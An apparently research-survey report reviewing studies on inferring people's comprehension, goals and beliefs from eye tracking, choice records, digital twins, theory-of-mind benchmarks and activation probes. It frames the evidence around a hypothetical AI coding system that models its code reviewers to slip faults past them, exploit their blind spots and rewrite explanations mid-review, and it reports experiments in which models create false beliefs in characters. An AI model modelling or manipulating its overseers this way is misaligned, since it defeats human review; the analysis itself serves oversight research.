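| Dyslexia | 0.566 | 0.501 | 0.834 |

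The last column somewhat overstates how much gaze helps, since it shows the best of a dozen models, chosen after the results were known. Even so, gaze adds less than 0.03 to any of the comprehension scores. On OneStop, models that used gaze without any information about the words scored between 0.50 and 0.53.

The tasks closest to a reviewer's work are those that involve judging a claim or detecting expertise. For claims, no gaze model beat the text-only one, though the recordings came from only five people. For expertise, the advantage of 0.025 is smaller than the variation between splits of the data. A model using gaze alone detected dyslexia well, but dyslexia is very different because it affects how a person reads in general.

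The averages don't show how poorly the text-only model did with new texts in two EyeBench tasks. In *SBSAT RC*, it scored 0.671 with new readers, better than any model with gaze, but only 0.437 with new texts. In *PoTeC RC*, it scored 0.482 with new texts, while a simple gaze-only model reached 0.559. This matters for reviewers because a code change is nearly always a new text, and Ruth is a reader the system already knows. The difficulty of a new text is harder to learn from other people's answers, so gaze may be slightly more useful there, although 0.559 is still close to guessing.

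LEXIC is recent evidence on how much can be inferred from gaze with almost no information from the text. Its AUROC on OneStop was 0.529 for new texts and 0.554 for new readers. Lee, Go and colleagues list scores of 0.56 to 0.63 for the best published models, but these are not directly comparable because those models also process the text and their scores pool all three tests. LEXIC's pooled score is 0.542, while the text-only model in EyeBench scores 0.611 without using gaze.

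With a cutoff chosen in advance, LEXIC had a balanced accuracy of 53.5% for new readers, which is too low to be of much use. If it is equally good at identifying right and wrong answers, then in 1,000 readings, of which 188 lead to a wrong answer, it would flag about 101 of the 188 and about 378 of the other 812. Only 21% of the flagged readings would lead to a wrong answer, compared with 18.8% of all readings.

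LEXIC's contribution is its efficiency. It takes up 166 kilobytes and produces an estimate in 1.4 milliseconds on one core of a laptop processor. If somebody finds a stronger signal of comprehension in gaze, limited computing power is unlikely to prevent its use.

### What the reader is looking for

The OneStop recordings are much better evidence of why a person is reading. In *Decoding Reading Goals from Eye Movements*, Shubi, Hadar and Berzak (2024) trained models to distinguish people who had seen the question in advance from those who had not. The best single model was right 90.3% of the time, and a combination of 12 models reached 91.3%. Chance was 50%, and a baseline that used only reading time per word scored 59.0%. Accuracy was 77.6% with only the first 5% of fixations, which took 1.5 seconds on average.

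The best single model was right 90.9% of the time for readers who were not in the training data. Each person read all their paragraphs in the same condition, so a model could learn to identify individual readers and match them to their group, but this would only work for readers in the training data.

In *Decoding Open-Ended Information Seeking Goals from Eye Movements in Reading*, Hadar, Shubi and colleagues (2025) tried to identify which question a reader had in mind. Each paragraph had three possible questions, two about the same stretch of text and one about a different stretch. The best model picked the right question 49.3% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. It identified the right stretch 70.9% of the time, compared with about 55% for guessing, which is above half because two of the three questions share a stretch. When choosing between those two questions, the model was right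 57.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Readers with a question in mind tend to hurry through irrelevant material and slow down at the part they need. The more efficiently they did this, the easier it was for the model to identify their question. Hadar and colleagues also had language models, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro, write out the question from the text and the gaze record. Given a few examples, Gemini produced questions that beat comparable ones written without gaze data, but its performance fell considerably on new texts.

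### Recognizing a face

Gaze can also show that a person recognizes something. In a concealed-information test, an examiner mixes items that only someone with inside knowledge would recognize with similar neutral ones, and checks whether the person responds differently to the two kinds. *Resistance of a short-term memory concealed information test with famous faces* (Delmas, Ciocan and colleagues, 2023) reports that Japanese police carry out about 5,000 such tests a year. The classic versions measure reaction times, brain responses or other bodily signals, but researchers have also tried measuring eye movements.

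The most accurate result comes from a staged terror plot in *Concealed information revealed by involuntary eye movements on the fringe of awareness* (2020). Participants each chose a "terror target" and spent about 20 minutes learning the target's face, name and place of residence. They then watched sets of eight items, flashed so briefly among masking images that they were barely visible. Their involuntary eye movements revealed the chosen target for every participant, whereas a random guess would be right one time in eight. The conditions were favorable, though, because the tracking quality was high, the participants had just studied the target, and the examiners had included the right answer among the options.

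How well eye movements reveal knowledge depends heavily on whether people can control them. In *Detecting concealed familiarity using eye movements* (2019), participants saw four faces at once, some taken from their own Facebook accounts. When asked to hide which faces they knew, they still tended to look more at the familiar one. When told to look equally at all four, they no longer did. In an earlier version by Lancry-Dayan and colleagues, people had to memorize the faces for a short time. They looked more at the unfamiliar faces and could not fully suppress this even when they tried.

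Recognition can also change how people look at a single face, typically leading to fewer and longer fixations. Millen and Hancock (2019), in *Eye see through you!*, told one group to look at every face in a fixed order, from forehead to chin, and reported that eye tracking could still reveal recognition. The method works less well for things other than faces. Millen, Hope and Hillstrom (2020), in *Eye spy a liar*, found several reliable signs that people recognized personally familiar faces, but only one sign, fewer fixations, for familiar scenes and objects.

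A review tool could in principle run a similar test by showing Ruth the names of software libraries, but these experiments give little reason to expect the test to work as well with names as with faces. Even a perfect result would show only that she had come across the tax library before, not that she trusted its rounding.

### Gaze data without permission

Blocking an app's access to the eye tracker may not keep gaze private. Some virtual reality headsets save computing power by drawing the scene in full detail only where the wearer is looking. The graphics workload then depends on the direction of gaze, and ordinary apps can often read measures of that workload, such as the frame rate. Maynard, Amjad and colleagues (2026) showed in *EyeSpy* that an app could infer the wearer's gaze from those measures.

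Their average errors ranged from about 1 to 4.4 degrees on two headsets and a desktop system, comparable to the accuracy of typical eye trackers. Permission prompts and noise added to the tracker's output do not stop the attack, because the app never uses that output. The researchers also built detectors that reliably flagged the attack from short stretches of performance data.

On a screen 60 centimeters away, an error of 4 degrees is about 4 centimeters, or several lines of text. Gaze data with that error can still show which window or picture has someone's attention, but the comprehension models require data on which word a reader is looking at. The leak is therefore more likely to expose what interests people than what they have understood.

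### What a tracker would add at the payroll company

The company's log already shows which files each reviewer opened. An eye tracker would add which lines they looked at, and this record is probably the most useful gaze data for a system trying to get faults past Ruth. If her eyes regularly skip calls to the tax library, the system has good reason to expect her to miss a fault there, even without knowing whether she trusts the library or has forgotten about it. If she does look at the line, current models could infer almost nothing about whether she understood it.

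Even the weak comprehension results may be better than a tracker could achieve in an office. The OneStop tracker took 1,000 measurements a second in a laboratory and was accurate to the character. EyeBench accepts only recordings with at least 500 measurements a second. Ghosh and colleagues describe how changing light, head movements and reflections from glasses make eye tracking harder with cameras in ordinary settings. The OneStop participants were also reading short newspaper paragraphs in their first language, whereas Ruth reads code and can scroll back. Better language models might extract more from eye recordings, but they would probably also be better at judging a text's difficulty without the recordings.

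Ruth's purpose would be easier to detect, and a system could detect it quickly enough to act on it while she was still reading. Hadar and colleagues suggest that future reading software could simplify a text or add relevant information in response to what the reader seems to want. They intend this to help readers who have explicitly agreed to it. In a review tool, the same feature would let the system being reviewed rewrite its explanation of a change while Ruth was still checking it.

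## Inferring beliefs from choices

Even without an eye tracker, the payroll company has records of which files each reviewer opened and which changes they approved. A system can infer the beliefs behind these choices only if it already knows something about what the person wanted, because the same choice could otherwise fit many different beliefs. Language models can also skip this inference and predict a person's next answer directly from earlier ones. Their predictions are right fairly often, but largely because people tend to give similar answers.

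### Reasoning backward from an action

The standard method for inferring beliefs from actions is Bayesian inverse planning. It starts with a forward model, which assumes that people tend to choose whatever would best serve their aims if their beliefs were true. It then uses Bayes' rule to work backward from an observed action to the beliefs and aims that would have made it likely.

*Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) illustrates how people infer beliefs from choices with the example of a hungry student on a campus with Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks but only two parking spots. From his office, the student can see the Korean truck in one spot, but a building hides the other. He walks past the Korean truck, looks behind the building, finds the Lebanese truck there and goes back to the Korean one. People who watch this usually conclude that he wanted Mexican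 food most and thought the Mexican truck might be behind the building, although that truck never appears.

Let b be a possible belief, g a possible aim (or goal) and a the action. The joint posterior, which gives a probability to every pair of belief and aim, is:

P(b, g | a) = P(a | b, g) × P(b, g) / P(a)

P(b, g) is how likely the pair was before the action, and P(a | b, g) is how likely someone with that belief and aim would be to act this way. P(a) is the sum of P(a | b, g) × P(b, g) over all pairs, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. For several actions, the observer multiplies P(b, g) by the likelihood of each one.

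People do not always pick the best action, so these models usually make the probability of an action proportional to exp(β × U), where U is how well the action serves the person's aim if the belief is true. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and at a high β they almost always choose the best action.

In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) tested a model that also works out what the student can see from each place and how this changes his beliefs. They showed 16 people food-truck animations and asked how much the student liked each truck and what he had thought was behind the building when he set out. The table gives the correlation between each model's answers and the participants' average ratings across 73 scenarios. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall in exact proportion, and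 0 means they are unrelated.

| Model | Desires | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Assumes the student knows where every truck is | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Assumes walking costs the student nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Uses only cues from movement, such as heading toward a spot | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The full model matched people's judgments of desires closely and their judgments of beliefs fairly well. The movement cues did just as well on beliefs, so the belief results alone are not strong evidence for inverse planning. In a second, more convincing experiment, 176 people had to work out where three food carts stood from a student's path alone. The full model's correlation with their answers was 0.91, compared with 0.61 for the movement cues.

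These figures measure agreement with human observers, not accuracy, because a cartoon student has no real beliefs to check. The researchers also left out five scenarios in which no belief or desire would have made the student's path sensible. In the 2011 study, such scenarios had produced most of the model's largest errors.

Beliefs are harder to infer than desires, and Baker and colleagues suggested in 2011 that this is because actions indicate beliefs less directly. When someone reaches for a glass, for example, the movement indicates what they want more directly than what they think is in the glass.

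Later work improved the match for beliefs. In *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) had 100 people watch a player collect keys from closed boxes to reach a gem. The participants rated statements such as "The player believes that there is a red key in box 1." The model's correlation with their ratings was 0.93 for goals and 0.92 for beliefs. For simplicity, however, the study used a player who always knew where the keys were, so it did not test false beliefs, which matter most when a reviewer misses a fault.

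In all these studies, researchers listed the possible beliefs and aims by hand. That is feasible for three trucks but not for everything a reviewer might think about a piece of code. *AutoToM*, by Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), instead uses a language model to propose a few plausible beliefs and aims and estimate each probability in the formula. If the answer is uncertain, the program adds more mental states or looks at earlier actions. AutoToM outperformed other methods on several theory-of-mind benchmarks. It makes inverse planning possible in an office, but its accuracy is limited by how well the language model estimates a particular person's behavior.

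### One opened log file

Suppose that before approving a change, Imran opens the log file that records how it performed in testing. He may suspect a fault, he may be a careful reviewer who routinely reads such files, or both or neither may be true. In the table, these four combinations are equally likely beforehand, and the chances that he would open the file in each case are invented.

| Imran is | Chance of opening | Prior | Chance × prior | Posterior |
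|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious and careful | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.2375 | 0.42 |
| Suspicious and hurried | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.1500 | 0.27 |
| Unsuspicious and careful | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.1500 | 0.27 |
| Unsuspicious and hurried | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.0250 | 0.04 |

The fourth column adds up to 0.5625, and dividing each entry by that total gives the posterior. The first two rows then show that the probability that Imran is suspicious has risen from 0.50 to 0.69.

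If Imran's past reviews show that he is careful, only the two careful rows count, and the probability of suspicion is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60), or 0.61. If they show that he is hurried, the probability is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.10), or 0.86. The same click is much stronger evidence of suspicion when it comes from someone who rarely looks.

The pattern reverses if Imran leaves the file closed. The probability that he is suspicious is then 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.40), or 0.11, if he is a careful reviewer, and 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.90), or 0.31, if he is a hurried one. A system inferring when Imran trusts a change would therefore learn more from the files he leaves closed if he is usually thorough.

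### Many beliefs fit the same choice

The table also shows two kinds of reviewer who open 60% of log files: one suspicious and hurried, the other unsuspicious and careful. If the system has data only on how often Imran opens them, it can't determine which kind he is, even after a thousand more changes.

Economists and decision theorists call this the identification problem. Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, explains it with a woman whose husband is paralyzed and may recover within a year. She is indifferent between buying and not buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralyzed. If a dollar is worth the same to her either way, she must put his chance of staying paralyzed at 10%. But she may value money more if he recovers and they can spend it together. If she values it twice as much in that case, the same indifference implies a 2/11 chance, or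 about 18%.

An observer cannot tell which of the two explanations is right by watching her bet on his recovery, however many bets she makes. Each possible outcome affects her decision only through its probability multiplied by the value of what she would get. If the observer doubles the probability and halves the value, the product stays the same, and so does every choice she would make. Leonard Savage, who helped found modern decision theory, admitted in a letter that "the problem is serious, but I am willing to live with it".

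A reviewer's choice can also fit different beliefs. Suppose Ruth checks the tax library only if the expected time spent repairing a missed fault exceeds the hour that checking would take, and she decides not to check. She may think there is a 1% chance of a fault that would take 50 hours to repair, or a 10% chance of one that would take five. The expected repair time is half an hour either way, so her choice doesn't show whether she trusts the library, as in the first case, or has real doubts about it, as in the second.

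Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's or machine's aims from its behavior. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes three further sources of ambiguity in these inferences. First, any behavior is consistent with someone not caring about anything. Second, multiplying all of someone's values by the same positive number changes none of their choices. Third, the observer may not have seen the person in a situation where two explanations would lead to different actions.

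All three arise even if the person always chooses perfectly. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) showed that the problem gets worse if the person may be irrational in unknown ways. The paper divides behavior into a reward, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which is everything that turns wants into actions, including biases and false beliefs. With no limits on the planner, any reward fits any behavior. Ruth's approvals fit a reviewer who wants correct payslips and chooses sensibly, but they fit one who wants wrong payslips and always picks the action that defeats her purpose equally well.

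Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the second one, even though it seems absurd. The reversed explanation is about as simple as the sensible one, measured by the length of the shortest computer program that describes each. Some useless explanations are even simpler, such as that Ruth wants nothing and just follows a fixed rule. Their proofs concern rewards, but false beliefs are part of the planner, so an observer who cannot determine the planner cannot determine the beliefs either.

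This result limits belief inference less than it seems to, because it rules out only inference from behavior alone. People also rely on assumptions about what others want. Ruth's colleagues assume that she wants the payroll to be right, and they are nearly always correct. An AI system trained on human writing can make the same assumption.

### What narrows the possibilities

Beyond the choices themselves, knowing a person's aim helps most in inferring their beliefs. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of tennis players, whose choices of serve can reveal what they believe about their chances because we know they want to win. Researchers in this field often do the reverse, assuming that people's beliefs about the world are broadly accurate and inferring what they want. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust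 know of, researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travelers trade off time, distance, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16% to 24%.

Tsakas's own solution is to ask about something in which the person has no stake. Suppose the husband enters a drug trial with a 50% chance of getting the real drug, and his wife doesn't learn whether he got it. She bets on whether he did, and the bet counts only if he recovers. Money is then worth the same to her whether she wins or loses, because he is well in both cases, so the bet reveals her belief. A second bet, which counts only if he stays paralyzed, works the same way.

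Suppose her bets show that she would put the chance he got the drug at 60% if he recovered and 30% if he did not. Her overall probability of recovery, r, must then satisfy 0.6r + 0.3(1 − r) = 0.5, so r = 2/3. By Bayes' rule, she believes his chance of recovery on the placebo is 0.4 × (2/3) / 0.5, or about 53%. Her insurance choices could not reveal this belief.

Review tools record how people behave under varying conditions, though they do not offer bets. If Imran opens as few configuration files on quiet days as on busy ones, hurry is a poor explanation for skipping them. If he opens them whenever Petra is on vacation, he was probably relying on her to check them. He could also tell someone why he skips them. A simple count of opened files would not include any of this information.

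A system whose only goal is to get its changes approved may not need to solve the identification problem. Explanations that fit Ruth's past behavior equally well also predict the same behavior in similar situations. Their predictions differ when something changes. Suppose Ruth reads that 5% of releases of the tax library contain a rounding fault. If she had assumed a 1% chance of a 50-hour repair, the expected repair time rises to 2.5 hours and she starts checking. If she had assumed a 10% chance of a five-hour repair, it falls to 15 minutes and she still doesn't check. The problem matters more for privacy, because a manager who reads that Ruth distrusts the library, or that Imran supports a union, may be reading only one of several explanations that fit the data equally well.

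### Right and wrong answers

Knowledge tracing is a form of belief inference that avoids much of this trouble. Tutoring software uses it to estimate students' knowledge from their right and wrong answers. The software assumes that students want to answer correctly, so a wrong answer is evidence about their knowledge and not their aims.

Albert Corbett and John Anderson developed the best-known version in the 1990s. It tracks the probability L that a student has mastered a particular skill, using three other numbers. The slip rate s is the chance that someone who has the skill answers wrongly anyway, the guess rate g is the chance that someone without it answers correctly, and t is the chance of learning the skill between one question and the next. After each answer the program applies Bayes' rule:

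- After a right answer: L′ = L(1 − s) / [L(1 − s) + (1 − L)g]
- After a wrong answer: L′ = Ls / [Ls + (1 − L)(1 − g)]

It then allows for learning, so the estimate going into the next question is L′ + (1 − L′)t.

Suppose the skill is recognizing a half-cent rounding fault, and the program starts with a 50% chance that Ruth has it. Let s be 0.1, g be 0.2 and t be 0.1. If she misses a fault, L′ is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.40), or 0.11, and the allowance for learning raises the estimate to 0.20. If she catches it, the estimate rises to 0.84. At an estimate of 0.20, she has a 34% chance of catching the next fault (0.20 × 0.9 + 0.80 × 0.2).

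Researchers now mostly use neural networks trained on large collections of students' answers. On the common public data sets, these networks typically reach an AUROC of about 0.75 to 0.85 when predicting whether a student's next answer will be right. Some of this performance comes from differences in how hard the questions are, as it did in the reading experiments. Still, people's past answers seem to be much better evidence of what they know than their eye movements are. The best AUROC from eye movements on the OneStop recordings was 0.629.

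Knowledge tracing needs an answer key, and code review normally lacks one because nobody knows at the time which approved changes contain faults. Customers' error reports provide the key later, and each fault that Ruth approved then counts as a wrong answer in her record. An AI system that wrote the code might have the key much earlier if it can recognize the faults it introduced.

### Digital twins

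A digital twin is a model that uses one person's past answers to predict how they will answer new questions. The builder usually puts the past answers into a language model's prompt and asks the model to reply as that person would. A twin can predict what the person will say or choose without inferring their beliefs separately from their preferences.

Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, review the main attempts. Joon Sung Park and colleagues had an AI interview 1,052 Americans for two hours each and built a twin from each transcript. Because people don't always repeat their answers, the researchers asked participants the same questions again two weeks later and divided each twin's accuracy by the participant's own consistency. If someone repeats 80% of their answers and the twin gets 66% right, the normalized score is about 0.83.

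Twins based on two-hour interviews averaged 0.83 on the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey, compared with 0.74 for twins based only on demographics. On economic games, in which people make choices about money, the interview-based twins scored only 0.66.

Twin-2K-500 is a public data set for building and testing digital twins. According to Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026), in *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, it contains 2,058 people's answers to 500 questions, and 88 of those questions, from 17 tasks, are held out for testing. Its creators' twins got about 72% of the held-out answers right, which is 88% of the accuracy people achieved in matching their own earlier answers when asked again.

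A twin can get a high score without knowing anything about the person. Suppose five reviewers rate a library's reliability from 1 to 7 and answer 3, 4, 4, 5 and 6. A program that predicts 4 for everyone misses by 0.8 points on average. Twin researchers commonly use an accuracy scale on which a miss of six points, the largest possible, counts as 0% and a perfect match as 100%. The program scores 87% on that scale, even though it can't tell which reviewer trusts the library most and which trusts it least.

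Peng and colleagues found almost exactly this when they tested twins on 164 outcomes in 19 smaller studies with people from Twin-2K-500. Kinzinger and Hartmann also report these results.

| What the model knows about the person | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing, and it answers at random | 62.9% |
| Nothing, but it answers as it sees fit | 73.4% |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% |
| Full survey history | 74.8% |

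Given the full history, the model beat random answers by 11.9 points, but it beat them by 10.5 points without any information about the person. The correlation between the twins' answers and people's answers to the same question averaged only 0.197. The twins' answers also varied less than the real people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

Newer models have not clearly fixed this. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) tested several, including DeepSeek V4-Flash, on the 17 Twin-2K-500 tasks. Accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%, but most correlations on individual questions were below 0.30. On about half the tasks, they were no better than a random baseline.

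Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in twins based on ordinary writing. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, they gave four older models people's Facebook posts and had them fill in a personality questionnaire as each person. Having the posts did not consistently make the models' answers more accurate, and adding more posts did not reliably help. The models did best on people with middling scores, for whom a typical answer is nearly right. The study tested personality rather than beliefs, but twins would probably also be less accurate for an overseer with unusual opinions.

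### When the right history helps

Some twins have distinguished between people much better than those in the Twin-2K-500 studies. Kinzinger and Hartmann built twins of 500 members of a long-running German household survey and tested them on 183 held-out questions. The best accuracy was 78.8% and the best correlation was 0.590. A program that gives everyone the same answer could not achieve that correlation. The survey covers matters such as jobs, family and household equipment, where one answer often narrows down another, which may explain the difference. Giving the twins more information helped, but with diminishing returns, and the raw record of past answers gave better accuracy than a written summary of the person.

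AI can sometimes predict people's choices more accurately from a few relevant survey answers than from their full survey history. In *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026) predicted whether 30 people would buy 20 products at given prices. With each person's full survey history, a small GPT-5.4 model was right about 57% of the time. Using data from other people and products, the researchers then developed a method that gave the model only the answers to seven questions about restraint in spending and taste for unusual brands, along with rules for when each mattered. This raised accuracy to 62%. Larger models with the full history did not do significantly better than the small model using this method. When people answered the same purchase questions twice, their answers matched 85% of the time, so the method was still well below that ceiling.

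Ye and colleagues got a smaller gain, about 1.2 points over the full history, by sorting people's answers into background, ways of deciding, and values. Most of the gain came from the values section.

Ruth's records are better suited to a twin than most of these data sets, because she has faced nearly the same question hundreds of times: whether to approve a change to the payroll code.

A system built to exploit Ruth's blind spots could still misjudge them, because Zhang and Ma's twins tended to reason better than the people they imitated. A misleading figure in a question about the number of African countries pulls people's estimates toward it, but three of the models gave the correct answer, 54, at least 92% of the time. In a standard test of whether people see harm from acting as worse than harm from doing nothing, about 45% refuse a vaccine, but five of the models refused it less than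 10% of the time. A twin of Ruth built on a language model that handles tax rounding correctly may therefore predict that she will catch a fault she would miss.

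## Testing what language models represent about a person

If a digital twin predicts that Ruth will catch a rounding fault only because the model behind it would, it has failed to separate what she knows from the information available to the model. Researchers have two main ways of testing whether language models make this separation. They ask the models what people believe, and they read the models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. When tested on short stories, recent models are good at working out which characters know what, but many are much worse at predicting what a character will do as a result. Models' activations contain information about users, but the best-known evidence that this information amounts to a user model is weaker than it first appeared.

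### Where Bob will look

Most of the questions are variations on the false-belief task, in which a child has to say where a character will look for her toy. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which Alice puts a ball in a box, Bob leaves, and Alice moves the ball to a basket. The correct answer is that Bob will look in the box, because he didn't see Alice move the ball.

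Researchers have argued for years about how to interpret the results. According to *Mind Your Theory* (Wagner, Alon and colleagues, 2024), Michal Kosinski credited newer models with an ability like children's, and others then found that slight changes to a story could change a model's answers.

A model can also correctly predict that Bob will look in the box but be wrong about what Bob thinks Alice believes. Bob missed the move, so he should assume that Alice also thinks the ball is in the box. To test for such mistakes, Bawatneh and colleagues had models list the beliefs of every character in 895 short stories. The best lists had an F1 score of about 62 out of 100. Models did better at classifying beliefs they were given, with up to 86% accuracy. They had the most trouble working out which facts each character had access to. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the answer key, so errors in the key may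 explain some of the shortfall. The researchers had first compared its work with human annotations of 21 other stories.

### From a belief to an action

Even when a language model correctly infers what Ruth believes, it often fails to predict what she will do. *DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) reports that in an earlier test, SimpleToM, leading models could reliably infer the mental states of characters in invented stories but not the behavior that followed. For example, a model might correctly say that Ruth doesn't know the tax library rounds incorrectly, then predict that she will reject the change because of the rounding error.

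Yadav and colleagues found a similar gap with real conversations from counseling, emotional support and persuasion. In one task, a model read part of a conversation and chose which of four descriptions fit a speaker's beliefs, desires, intentions, emotions, knowledge or trust. Most of the 14 models were right at least 80% of the time. In the other task, the model saw the correct descriptions but not the conversation, and chose which of four continuations came next. Most models did no better than chance, scoring around 25% or lower. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the only clear exception, at about 83%.

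A human expert correctly answered all 20 questions in a sample from the second task, so the task is possible, but it is artificial because it leaves out some of the conversation. A system studying Ruth would have her old comments and verdicts, and the models' scores rose steadily as the researchers restored more of the conversation. GPT-4o wrote the descriptions of what the speakers were thinking, and people then checked them. The "correct" beliefs are therefore careful guesses, which may differ from what the speakers would have said about themselves.

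### Making someone believe something

A more demanding test is to have the model make someone believe something. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) calls this ability planning theory of mind. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tested it without letting the models persuade anyone through conversation. The models could only send characters in and out of rooms, move objects and change their state. For example, a model might have to make Liam believe that Ava is in the break room when she isn't. One solution is to let Liam see Ava enter the break room, send him out and then move her.

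The test had 120 goals, some of which combined up to three such beliefs or involved beliefs about other people's beliefs. Each goal appeared in five settings, including a hospital and a wedding reception, which made 600 tasks. Forty people recruited online each did 15 of these tasks by clicking and dragging. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the tasks and was the only model to do better than the human participants.

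The models also answered ordinary questions about stories in which the same goals had already been met. The table covers the 440 tasks that involved a false belief. A model passed the question version of a task only if it answered every question about the story correctly.

| Model | Passed by answering questions | Passed by acting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.8% | 79.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7% | 47.5% |
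| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80.9% | 36.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.1% | 33.6% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10.0% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.3% | 0.0% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best at answering questions, but GPT-5 was more than twice as good at acting. A model's score on ordinary false-belief questions may be a poor guide to what it can do with the same skill. Much stronger models have come out since, so the 80% figure is probably too low for current ones.

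GPT-5's success depended more on the setting than the human participants' did. Its success rates in the five settings had a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, compared with about 1 point for people. Slater and colleagues suggest that models may rely more on associations between words than on one general ability.

Both the models and the people had more trouble creating false beliefs than true ones. Slater and colleagues consider this encouraging because it may mean that models are better at honest tasks than deceptive ones. But the difference was much smaller for GPT-5, so it may not last. The characters were also unusually easy to manipulate, because they went wherever the model sent them. The researchers told the models which beliefs to create, so the results don't show whether a model would ever try this on its own.

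### How much is keeping track of events

A recent objection is that many of these tests hardly measure reasoning about beliefs. Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, point out that a model can fail in three ways. It can misread an event, lose track of how events change the situation, or know exactly what happened and still draw the wrong conclusion about someone's beliefs. To find out which failures matter most, they built a program called PDDL-MIND:

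1. A language model turns the opening of the story into a formal list of facts, such as who is in which room.
2. The model turns the rest of the story into a list of actions, such as Mary moving to the kitchen.
3. An ordinary program applies the actions one at a time under fixed rules, skips any that are impossible, and records the situation after each.
4. The language model answers the question using this record.

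They tested it with GPT-4o on MMToM-QA, a set of questions about one person doing things around a house, and MuMA-ToM, a set about several people acting and talking.

| Method | MMToM-QA | MuMa-ToM |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, reasoning from the story | 61.4% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4o with the list of actions only | 77.4% | 79.6% |
| GPT-4o with the full record | 88.3% | 88.8% |
| AutoToM (inverse planning) | 83.0% | 81.4% |
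| People | 82.5% | 93.5% |

Most of GPT-4o's errors disappeared when another program kept track of events. A third test, FanToM, uses conversations that some characters partly miss. GPT-4o's score on it rose from 45% to about 79%, compared with 87.5% for people. Yi and colleagues conclude that models lose points on these tests mainly because they misread and lose track of events.

They also inspected 40 of the remaining errors and attributed 27 to faulty reasoning about beliefs or goals. In one story, Karen opens a microwave, sees chips inside and leaves them there. GPT-4o wrongly concluded that she had been looking for chips.

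Whether the objection succeeds depends on what counts as keeping track of events. PDDL-MIND's record includes which objects each character has seen and which remarks each has heard. Working this out is a large part of the false-belief task, since Bob's belief follows almost directly from what he saw. It is also close to what Bawatneh and colleagues found hardest for models. The same results could therefore mean that GPT-4o was bad at a central part of theory of mind, and that a simple program can do that part when the story's rules are simple. Yi and colleagues also wrote those rules by hand. When GPT-4o had to write them itself, it scored 74.9% and 78.9%.

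A high score on a test about characters' beliefs is limited evidence that a model can reason about minds more generally. Yi and colleagues recommend that people designing new tests first give models a verified record of events and see which questions are still hard. Wagner and colleagues point out that a model must first decide whether anyone's beliefs matter. A question about where Bob thinks Alice thinks the ball is makes it obvious that they do, and GPT-4o was nearly perfect at identifying how many layers of belief a question involved. The researchers want tests in which the model has to make that decision while interacting with others and consider a range of possible beliefs instead of one right answer.

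### From Bob to Ruth

At the payroll company, the story tests are most relevant when a reviewer's belief follows from what that reviewer has seen. If the log shows that Imran never opened a configuration file, a system needs little more than the skill tested in Bob's case to infer that Imran probably doesn't know what the file contains. A system that writes the summary of each change also controls part of what reviewers see, much as GPT-5 controlled what the characters saw.

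The tests are a poor guide to how well a model can infer beliefs that vary from person to person. Anyone who had left the room would be wrong about the ball, so a model can answer correctly without knowing anything about Bob in particular. Ruth's trust in the tax library, however, may come from years of experience that aren't in any log, and another reviewer who had opened the same files might distrust it. Predicting her belief is more like predicting a particular Hacker News user's stance, which the tested models did correctly only about 28% of the time.

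### Reading a model's activations

A model may have information about a person that its answers do not reveal. Researchers look for it with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property of the person from the model's activations.

At each layer, a language model represents each piece of text as a list of numbers. In Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open-weight chatbot from Meta, the list has 5,120 numbers. To train a linear probe to predict whether a user went to college, researchers run many labeled conversations through the model and save the list at a chosen point in each one. They then fit a weight for every number in the list. The probe multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the results to get z, and turns z into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). If the list had only two numbers, 2 and −1, and the weights were 1.5 and 0.5, z would be 2.5 and the probability about 92%. The researchers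 then test the probe on conversations they left out of training.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained probes to infer users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama-2-Chat-13B's activations. They could not find suitable real conversations with labeled users, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat generate 13,900 conversations. After the user's last message, they added "I think the age of this user is", or the equivalent phrase for another attribute, and read the activations at its end. The probes were right 94% to 98% of the time.

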